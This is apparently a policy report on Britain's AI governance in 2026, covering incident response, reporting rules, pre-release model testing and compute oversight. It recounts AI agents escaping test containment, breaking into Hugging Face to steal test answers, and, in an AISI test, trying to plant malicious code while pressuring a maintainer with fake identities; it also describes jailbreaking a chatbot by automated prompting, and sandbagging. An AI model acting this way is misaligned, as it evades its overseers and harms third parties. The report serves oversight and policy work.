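The next spending review will be a better test than any announcement. Separate multi-year funding for the Institute would suggest that the Treasury expects it to stay. A shrinking technical staff, or a remit widened to include promoting AI, would suggest the opposite. After the G20 summit in November 2027, Britain will have no presidency to prepare for, so it will be easier to tell whether ministers kept meeting because of the risk or because of the summit.

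The next general election, due by August 2029, could provide the strongest evidence. If a prime minister from another party kept the Institute's budget and its freedom to publish unwelcome findings, the arrangement would no longer depend on Burnham. Renaming the Institute would matter little, since it kept its main work when it was last renamed. The delivery units that closed lasted a median of four years, and the Taskforce would pass that age in July 2030.

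## Responding to AI incidents

A serious AI incident would test Britain's new AI arrangements within hours, rather than over years as spending reviews and elections will. Three incidents between July and November 2026 gave an early indication of who would be in charge.

### From detection to lessons

Responding to an AI incident involves noticing it, reporting it, judging how serious it is, deciding what to do, stopping the harm and learning from what happened. No single British body does all of this, and the arrangements depend on where the incident starts.

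Whoever runs the computers, such as a hospital, a ministry or an AI developer, usually has to detect an incident. If a ministry notices an attack, its security team calls the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Digital Service to help ministries respond. Bella Powell, one of the officials responsible, described this process to MPs in evidence published by the House of Commons. A developer whose agent has escaped has no equivalent contact. It can tell the AI Security Institute, but British law does not require it to.

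The next step is triage, which means judging how serious the incident is and who should lead the response. The Coordination Centre can do this for an ordinary attack on a ministry, and the NCSC can do it for many attacks elsewhere. They may also need the Institute's knowledge to work out whether an AI agent is responsible and whose agent it is. In October the government was still deciding how these bodies would work together on such a case.

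An organisation hit by an AI incident can disconnect its own computers at once. Decisions that affect several ministries go to ministers, usually in COBR, the government's emergency committee. Containing an AI agent may also require shutting it down where it runs, which only the developer or cloud provider can do quickly. No British law gives ministers a specific power to order this. Afterwards, the organisation that ran the affected system usually reviews the incident, so it is often investigating itself.

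### Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks, and had tried to keep them off the internet. The models got online through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

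The victim therefore noticed the attack before the company whose agents carried it out. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agent was responsible (Stimson, 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). Its agents had already hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline includes an observation from late May, but the company restarted its evaluations on 8 July. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* asked who authorised the restart, and whether anyone had passed the May observation to senior staff.

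As far as the public record shows, no government made a decision during the attack. The White House was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI's announcement (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and complained that it had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity as it happened. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Dozens of members of Congress, led by Democrat Greg Casar, asked for the logs. OpenAI sent some information but not the logs, and Casar's office called the response insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

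These requests may eventually produce a good account of what went wrong. But they all reached OpenAI after the damage, and the company could choose how much to answer, at least in Congress's case. Nobody outside OpenAI had a defined role in responding to the late-May warning, when an outsider might have prevented the attack.

### The Institute's own test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had targeted real people. *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a publicly used software project and created fake identities to pressure its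 volunteer maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

An alert on the morning of 28 July showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the agents' actions had begun on 25 July, so the incident may have lasted three days before anybody noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

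AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to clear up what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI had published its account by 6 August and said it intended to ask METR for an independent review. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, a risk it had accepted with earlier models, and admitted in the account that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also acknowledged that some instructions had wrongly implied that the agent had to exceed its limits to solve the task.

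Some observers thought the agents obviously should not have had open internet access so soon after the Hugging Face attack. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was more favorable, noting that AISI had released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done after their own incidents. Both the criticism of the test and the praise for the disclosure seem fair.

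The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test, caused the incident, contained it, told the victims and drew the lessons itself. This made the response fast, but anyone wanting a second opinion had to wait for a review that AISI was also arranging. It was also unclear to outsiders which ministry was responsible for AISI. On 6 August, about two weeks after the government announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still placed it in the science and technology ministry.

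### The Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November and took several services offline as a precaution. On Friday morning, the DWP (2026) announced that it was working with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, and that regular payments would continue. By Saturday it had confirmed a deliberate attack, Pylas (2026) reported in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*.

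In this case the early steps worked roughly as planned. The ministry controlled the computers, so it could switch them off without asking anyone, though this inconvenienced claimants. Online Universal Credit accounts were back by 3 December, but Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might come and go at first.

It was harder to establish what had attacked the DWP. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that he was confirming it. His office said only that the evidence suggested it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that the government had not said which agency made this judgement, or whether people had used AI or an agent had carried out the attack itself. Who should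 respond depends partly on which it was, because criminals using a chatbot are mainly a matter for the police and cyber defenders, while an escaped agent also has a developer who may be able to stop it.

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. He also asked the DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for other ministries, and asked the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid review of every ministry's cyber defences. The Prime Minister's Office gave no completion dates and did not say who would combine the findings.

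### The Covid-19 Inquiry and lead departments

When a cyberattack spreads to hospitals, banks and the electricity grid, no single department is obviously responsible for the response. Britain usually puts a lead department in charge, and in the early days of Covid-19 this was the health ministry. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that "too much was asked of" it, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

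The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the lead department model was not appropriate for preparing for emergencies that affect the whole system of government. A health ministry, for example, cannot direct schools, borders and the Treasury. The Inquiry recommended abolishing lead departments for such emergencies and requiring the Cabinet Office to lead the preparation instead.

The government's reply in January 2025 accepted the inquiry's aim but not its remedy. A minister told the House of Lords that the centre must take a leading role in emergencies such as a pandemic, but that lead departments still had value for smaller ones (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* described this as a rejection. Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, was also dissatisfied, and complained of "opaque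 language that conceals a lack of concrete action" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). Pat McFadden held that post at the time. By November 2026, when attackers got into the DWP's systems, he was running that department.

In June 2025 the UK government (2025) said the Cabinet Office now "co-leads" each risk that could affect the whole system, while lead departments remain in place beneath it. By March 2026 the government had also added principles for taskforces in long emergencies to the Amber Book, its crisis management guide, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

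Ministers have a reasonable case, because the officials who run hospitals know more about them than the Cabinet Office does. But with two leaders, each may wait for the other to act. The compromise also depends on someone classifying the emergency early. Officials usually have weeks to see that a pandemic will affect the whole country, but an AI agent could start in one hospital's booking system, which would look like a job for the health ministry, and spread to several other services the same day. The government needs to say who can declare that an AI incident has outgrown its lead department, and whether that person can do so outside working hours.

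### Reporting duties compared

Officials can only respond to incidents they hear about, and the rules on reporting incidents to them differ widely. The table compares the arrangements in force or proposed by early December 2026, including whether each would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

| Arrangement | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would it cover a similar attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
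| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (proposed) | Essential services, data centres and IT providers, to regulators and the NCSC | 24 hours for serious attacks | Only if the victim is within the Bill's scope |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Developers of the most advanced models, to the European AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Arguably not |
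| US federal arrangements | Developers, through a voluntary process still being designed in October | None | No general duty |
| China's cyber incident rules (in force) | Network operators, to regulators or the police | One hour for critical infrastructure; four for most others | By the victim, if serious enough |

The British Bill places the duty on victims rather than developers. When ministers introduced it in November 2025, they cited the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for the NHS. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). The Bill does not specify exactly which incidents count. Narayan told MPs that regulators would set thresholds for each sector with the organisations in it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to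 Questions*. This should produce sensible definitions, but an AI agent that does a little damage in each of four sectors might fall below every threshold.

In the EU, the duty to report incidents falls on developers, and lawyers disagree about what it covers. Herbosch thought the Hugging Face attack was reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) called the question unsettled, because OpenAI says the model behind the intrusion was internal and had never been put on the market. The AI Office publishes nothing about the reports it receives, so outsiders cannot tell how it has interpreted the law.

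California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets all these conditions. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Developers would have to know whether a model intended to deceive them before they could tell whether to report an incident, but one purpose of reporting is to help establish that intent. The AISI test would probably fall outside this definition too, because the agent tried to deceive a software volunteer, not its developer.

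Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report surprising AI behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later, so that staff aren't filling in forms while trying to stop an attack. They also want the information to reach people who can use it, but some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a company's internal use of its models. Their proposal would produce many more reports, most of them minor, that someone would have to read.

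The US Congress was considering two relevant bills. The FRONTIER Act was before the House, where a Democratic member wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in September. It would let the homeland security secretary halt a model after certain kinds of incident, The Next Web reported. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, thought there was little chance of any AI safety law before the November election.

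China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks to prepare for. China also has the shortest reporting deadlines. Under separate rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within one hour, and central ministries within two. Britain's Bill does not cover British ministries. But the Chinese deadlines apply to operators whose networks have suffered an incident, so they would do little to reveal a developer's near miss in which no network went down.

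### Britain's plans of October and November

On 12 October the government said it was preparing for incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that these "could play out quicker and wider" than other major incidents. The NCSC and AISI were to work out how to respond, and ministers would look at how organisations could report near misses. Ministers would also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control. These were the right subjects, but most of the commitments were only to examine them.

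Responsibility was spread so widely that any of the ministers involved could reasonably believe another was responsible for an escaped agent. The cyber, security and AI ministers were to jointly lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, would also lead a cross-government programme on cyber defence. The culture and digital ministry would join the NCSC and AISI in planning for agent incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

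Only one figure in the October plans could serve as a measure. Narayan said a central monitoring service had cut the time ministries take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Nobody published an equivalent figure for responding to an attack. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Muncaster that reporting rules would achieve little unless organisations could see what their agents were doing. She pointed to an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that had taken months to come to light. Her company sells monitoring tools, but the AISI test supports her point.

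November's announcements followed the attack on the DWP and did more about funding than about responsibility. By 3 December, the DWP had not estimated the cost of the attack, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A National Cyber Action Plan, which the government has delayed several times, is due on 9 December. If it makes one minister responsible for incidents that involve AI agents, it will settle the most important question the October plans left open.

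### An invented attack, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, an unreleased agent escapes while an American developer is testing it overnight. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, staff at an English hospital notice that something is copying files from the booking system. The agent gets into another hospital's systems every 90 minutes until somebody stops it.

| | Who knows | Who can order a shutdown | Who pays |
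|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The hospital's night staff, who think it is an ordinary attack | The hospital, for its own computers | The hospital, for overtime and cancelled appointments |
| Hour 6 | Five hospitals, the NCSC and the health ministry, but not the developer | Health officials can press other hospitals to disconnect; nobody in government can order the developer to stop | Each hospital, from its own budget |
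| Hour 24 | Ministers, the developer, regulators and the press | The developer, which stopped the agent at hour 10 and will decide when to resume testing | Hospitals and taxpayers, unless the developer agrees to pay or loses in court |

Between hours 6 and 9, officials discuss whether the NCSC, AISI or the health ministry should contact AI companies. They call the companies at hour 9, and the developer finds its agent and stops the test an hour later. By then the agent has reached seven hospitals. If a duty officer had called the few leading developers at hour 2 and asked each to check for contact with the first hospital, the developer might have stopped the agent by hour 4, after three hospitals. If the developer had learned of the attack only from a report filed at the Bill's 24-hour limit, the agent would have reached 17 hospitals.

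The developer itself could have caught the agent earlier. OpenAI says its responders pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule helps only if there is an alert, and in July the company took about a week to recognise its own agent. British officials could not rely on another authority's powers either. The European Commission can have a model restricted or recalled in the EU, but that would probably not stop an internal test in California.

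Twenty-four hours into the incident, the danger seems to be over, but the developer may want to restart its test on Monday. OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July, after the signs in May, and no British minister could have prevented it.

### What each view would add

A delivery unit would be of little use six hours into an incident, but beforehand it could find out that nobody had agreed who calls the developers and take the question to the Prime Minister. It could also follow up the three reviews that followed the DWP attack, which otherwise might not be acted on, as happened with lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

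Shared targets would help with the conflict between stopping an attack and keeping a service running. Cyber defenders have good reason to keep systems off until they are sure it is safe to restart them, while the DWP has claimants waiting. If both were accountable for how quickly an attack was contained and how quickly people got their accounts back, improving one figure at the expense of the other would show in both organisations' results.

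A single body with legal powers would be most useful before and after an emergency. A regulator could have demanded OpenAI's logs, which Congress asked for and did not get, and required an explanation before testing resumed. During an attack, phoning a cooperative company would probably be faster than issuing a legal order. AISI is a poor candidate for this role because it runs risky tests itself and would sometimes have to investigate its own staff.

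Sceptics of targets would point out that AISI's mistake in July was to rely on an old judgement about internet access after the models had changed, which no response-time figure would have revealed. They would give most weight to near misses, and the May activity at Hugging Face, almost two months before the attack, supports this view. Ministers should therefore not set a target for reducing reports of near misses, because the easiest way to meet it would be to stop looking for them.

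The outcome of the hypothetical case depends mostly on who calls whom, which ministers could decide now without legislation. Powers over logs and restarts also matter, but they need an Act of Parliament and could take years.

### A delivery plan

From January 2027 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, answers for Britain's response to incidents involving AI agents, because he already leads the cross-government work on cyber defence and does not run AISI. For the first year, the Treasury gives him £10 million of November's £500 million. About £2 million would staff desks around the clock at the NCSC, AISI and the culture and digital ministry, with roughly six people each, and the rest would pay for exercises and outside investigators. The target is to pass at least ten of twelve unannounced monthly exercises during 2027. To pass, the duty officer must name a lead ministry within one hour and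 get an answer from the right developer within two. Outsiders time the response and judge whether the decisions were sound. The AI Cabinet Committee reviews the results and any real incidents every quarter, and publishes them. After a third failed exercise, Jarvis explains the failure to the House of Commons and the Prime Minister gives the job and its budget to another minister.

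## Building the capacity to evaluate frontier models

Exercises can show how quickly officials respond to an attack, but governments also need to find out what the newest models can do. A government that tests a model before release can warn hospitals, ask the developer to strengthen safeguards and plan more realistic exercises. Britain has built one of the largest public bodies for this work, but events in June and September 2026 showed how much it depends on American companies and the American government.

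### What a test needs

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the AI Security Institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. These tests measure a model's safeguards, while others measure its abilities, such as whether it can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours.

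People who can design such tests are scarce. Outside its senior leadership, the Institute pays up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Recruits normally need to have lived in Britain for five years to get security clearance, which rules out more candidates. Hiring from the industry can also create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the Institute, sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined. A small body also relies heavily on a few people. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung, who helped build the Institute's research programme, gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair.

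Testers also need computing power, because they run each model many times. They need secure facilities because a successful test can produce instructions for a weapon, and an agent under test can escape, as the Institute's own agents did in July.

Access before release gives the developer time to repair its safeguards and ministries time to prepare. The kind of access matters too. The Institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their leading models, so they have to judge a model mainly by its behaviour. That is a problem if the model behaves differently when tested. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the Institute's then director, describes work on detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its abilities during a test.

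Finally, somebody has to act on the results. A developer can fix a model's safeguards, but the health ministry has to get hospitals to fix their computers.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report published in July by its former parent ministry, DSIT (2026). Beaumont had already given the figure of more than 30 in December 2025, so it is a poor guide to the pace of testing since then. It also doesn't count the models that developers released without a test.

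By mid-2026 the government had committed £360 million (about $480 million) to the Institute, The Star reports. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million for the year. The British sum covers several years, but even spread over ten years it would be almost five times the American amount per year.

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Main weakness |
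|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; £360 million by mid-2026; more than 30 models tested | Voluntary, usually before release | Cannot make a developer share a model |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million in 2026 | Voluntary, but the companies are American and the White House can press them | Little money |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned in 2024, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI | A legal power to demand access since August 2026 | Little experience of using that power |

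The United States has more influence than the Center's small budget suggests. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews of their models before release, and when the White House asked two developers to deal with American officials first, the British lost access for several weeks.

### What the Budget paid for

The £500 million that Burnham mentioned on 30 November came from the Budget of 28 October, the first under his Chancellor, John Healey. About a quarter of it is for the Institute. The table combines the items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) with two from Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

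| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute, for testing, research and technical standards | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence | £60 million |
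| National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to agents that escape their controls | £40 million |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million |
| Total | £479 million |

The remaining £21 million may be rounding or smaller items. If the Institute's £120 million is on top of the £360 million, its total funding since 2023 is about £480 million. The figures for earlier years are less clear. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the Institute would get £240 million from the June 2025 settlement, while the Prime Minister's Office now says the Spending Review money for testing and cyber defence combined is £200 million.

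OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is spending on it. The laboratory will not test the two companies' safeguards, but accepting so much help from them gives the government another reason to avoid a quarrel over access.

### The American cut-off in June

In June the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that in effect banned foreigners from using them. Anthropic then suspended both models for all its users. The American government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

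The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a debate on 16 June that shows how little control British ministers had. One peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. Another defended the Americans, saying that, as he understood it, they had found security flaws and used the legislation they had. The minister said the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation, but would not comment on another country's export controls.

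The Institute had tested both models before their release, so the cut-off did not affect those evaluations. According to one peer, the Institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this. If the peer was right, Britain had evidence of the danger before the release but no power to delay it, while the United States could take the models off the market within hours.

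### The model Anthropic kept back in September

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, with looser safeguards than usual. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to the Institute but had given similar American organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release testing, even though the company had signed an agreement with the British government in 2025 that, like those with OpenAI and Cohere, included a commitment to work with the Institute.

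The news raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute still worked with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before its public release (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

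By 25 September OpenAI's cooperation was in doubt too. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British saw them, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

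The White House request is the obvious explanation for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, but there is some doubt because news reports date the request to September and Anthropic launched the model on the 1st of that month. The company might also have wanted as few people as possible to have access to a model with loose safeguards, although it had let American testers in. The reason affects what Britain should do. If Anthropic made the choice itself, ministers could try to change its mind with better terms or a law, but if it was following the White House request, they would have to persuade Washington.

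Ministers persuaded Washington. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Trump's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the Institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a summit hosted by King Charles. He was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

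As of early December, the Institute has its early access back, but under an agreement that does not entitle it to keep that access. A new request from the White House could end it again.

### From a test of Mythos to other ministries

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. The Institute tested it and published its findings six days after the announcement.

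Ministers responded within weeks. On 22 April the security minister, Dan Jarvis, opened the government's CYBERUK conference in Glasgow by warning that AI was finding weaknesses faster than any human team could repair them. He cited the Institute's work with Anthropic, Futurescot reported. Jarvis announced £90 million over three years for cyber resilience and a security pledge for businesses. The pledge would form part of a National Cyber Action Plan due that summer, according to UK Government (2026). The NCSC advised companies and regulators, and published guidance with the Institute on preparing for frontier AI. The minister in the Lords debate said many basic precautions would also make the new models less effective.

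The NCSC also began work on Cyber Shield, which SecurityWeek described as a plan for AI agents to look for weaknesses, repair them and contain attacks across many organisations. Cyber Shield received its £60 million in the October Budget, six months after the Mythos test. That month Narayan said that frontier AI had found over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems during two trials.

It is hard to know how much of this followed from the Mythos test, because Jarvis had other reasons to act. The NCSC had dealt with over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, more than double the year before, according to the UK Government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). The £90 million went through existing schemes, and officials had already consulted more than 500 organisations on the action plan. The test probably made the warning more convincing and may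 have brought some of the money forward.

The public record does not show whether any computers have become safer. Ministers have announced advice, funding and a list of 1,000 possible weak spots, but they have not said how many organisations followed the advice or how many of the weak spots were real and are now repaired. The action plan is now due on 9 December, more than seven months after Jarvis promised it.

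That delay matters because other developers catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos, attackers could have had a similar model between August and November. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from organisations looking harder for AI use, and nobody has linked it to a particular model.

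### Three measures

Ministers could track access and follow-up with three measures, each with a different owner.

| Measure | Definition | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major releases tested | Advanced models that the Institute tested before anyone outside the developer could use them, divided by all such models released | Cabinet Office, which runs the Institute |
| Days of access | Working days between the Institute receiving the final version of a model and its release | Business and science ministry, which negotiates with developers |
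| Findings acted on | Share of findings for which a ministry completed the necessary change within 90 days | The ministry named in each finding, such as the health ministry for hospitals |

The Cabinet Office could raise the reported share of models tested by narrowing the definition of a release. If developers launched 12 advanced models in a year and the Institute tested nine of them beforehand, the share would be 75 per cent. If officials decided that the other three did not count as releases because they went only to approved partners, the share would become 100 per cent. That definition would have excluded Mythos 5.1. The Institute could also raise the share by counting an afternoon's work as a test. An outside body such as the National Audit Office should therefore draw up the list of models, including those available only to partners, and the Institute should publish the minimum that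 counts as a test. Even then, the measure would miss models that developers use internally and never release, such as one of the two behind July's attack on Hugging Face.

The definition counts days of access from the final version of a model, because including earlier versions could inflate the figure. If a developer shared an unfinished model for 30 days and the final one for two, the business ministry could otherwise report 32. The ministry should also publish the shortest periods of access, because an average can conceal them. If the Institute gets 20, 20, 15, 3 and 0 days with five models, the median is 15 days. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, is a good person to answer for this figure. He opposes a British law on the grounds that developers might withhold their models, so he should have to show that voluntary agreements bring enough time to test them.

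Ministries could claim to have acted on a finding by sending a letter about it. A ministry might report that it had dealt with 16 of 20 findings within 90 days, or 80 per cent. If ten of those had only led to new guidance, the true figure would be six, or 30 per cent. A finding should count as closed only when the Institute or the NCSC has checked that the weakness is gone. The Institute could also make ministries' results look better by recording only findings that are easy to fix, so outsiders would need to see some of the test results too.

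The 90-day limit is based on the Institute's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. The low end of that estimate is four months, about a month longer than the limit. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so ministers should review the limit whenever the Institute measures the gap again.

The AI Cabinet Committee could review the three figures every quarter, and the Institute could pay for the extra recording and checking from its £120 million. If a developer refuses access, the government should say so publicly within a week, much as MPs recommended in 2024. If a ministry misses the 90-day limit without a good reason, its minister should explain why to a committee of MPs. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, could examine findings that are too dangerous to publish. Parliament would also need quicker answers than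 it has had. Byrne (2026) complained in a letter to the Institute's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Getting access and using it

The best argument for a single body with legal powers comes from the Lords debate, where a peer asked for the Institute to be able to delay or prevent a dangerous launch. A law would help if a developer refused a test for its own reasons. It would help much less if the White House had asked the developer to refuse, because the company would then have to choose which government to obey and would probably choose its own. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the Institute as treading a delicate path as demands for regulation grow, which supports Ritchie's proposal to give any new power to a separate regulator.

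A shared target would help the government negotiate with the companies. The government both offers developers partnerships and asks them for access, so it has more to bargain with if the business ministry and the Cabinet Office act together. The 2025 agreement with Anthropic included a commitment to work with the Institute, but the Institute still did not get access to Mythos 5.1. If both ministries were accountable for the share of models tested, the next agreement might specify how many days of testing the Institute gets and what happens if a developer refuses.

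The delivery unit's supporters can cite the cyber action plan. Jarvis promised it for the summer, and a Prime Minister who reviewed the Mythos findings in July and September would have had to ask where it was. A unit could also track the 1,000 possible weak spots until somebody had repaired or ruled out each one. Delivery units have done best at this sort of work. The unit could not have ended the September dispute alone, but the change of policy in October suggests that ministers' attention has some effect in diplomacy too.

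The sceptics' objection applies most strongly to the tests. The Institute could examine every model for 20 days and still miss a danger if its tests were out of date or a model recognised that it was being tested. The AI Security Institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that this rate had increased. The Institute should therefore list, alongside the three figures, the abilities it could not test properly for each model, and say whether the obstacle was time, access or the lack of a good method.

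## Governing computing power

The AI Security Institute can test a frontier model only if the developer shares it. Compute governance gives a government another way to oversee development, because training such a model requires thousands of specialised chips, which leave traces in sales records, customs declarations and electricity bills. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, and in November 2026 its departments argued publicly over how to enforce the rules.

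### Why chips can be counted

Few companies design AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes the research group Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI measures each chip's computing power as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. By January 2026 the world had over 15 million H100 equivalents, which needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses.

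The biggest users also house their chips in very large data centres. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it passed 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025. At the ratio above, a site of that size needs roughly 200 megawatts, so the local grid operator knows about it years before it opens.

Researchers can say roughly where the chips went. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 landed in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But these figures rest partly on company accounts and analysts' estimates, which can miss smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who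 is using it, because a company can rent computing power from another continent.

Governments have five main ways to act on this information.

| Lever | What a government does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Requires permission before a company ships advanced chips abroad | Smuggling, and renting instead of buying |
| Reporting thresholds | Makes developers declare models trained with more than a set amount of computing | The set amount goes out of date |
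| Customer checks | Makes cloud firms find out who rents their chips and who owns the renter | Front companies |
| Data-centre permits | Controls land, building and grid connections | Officials usually judge the building, not its use |
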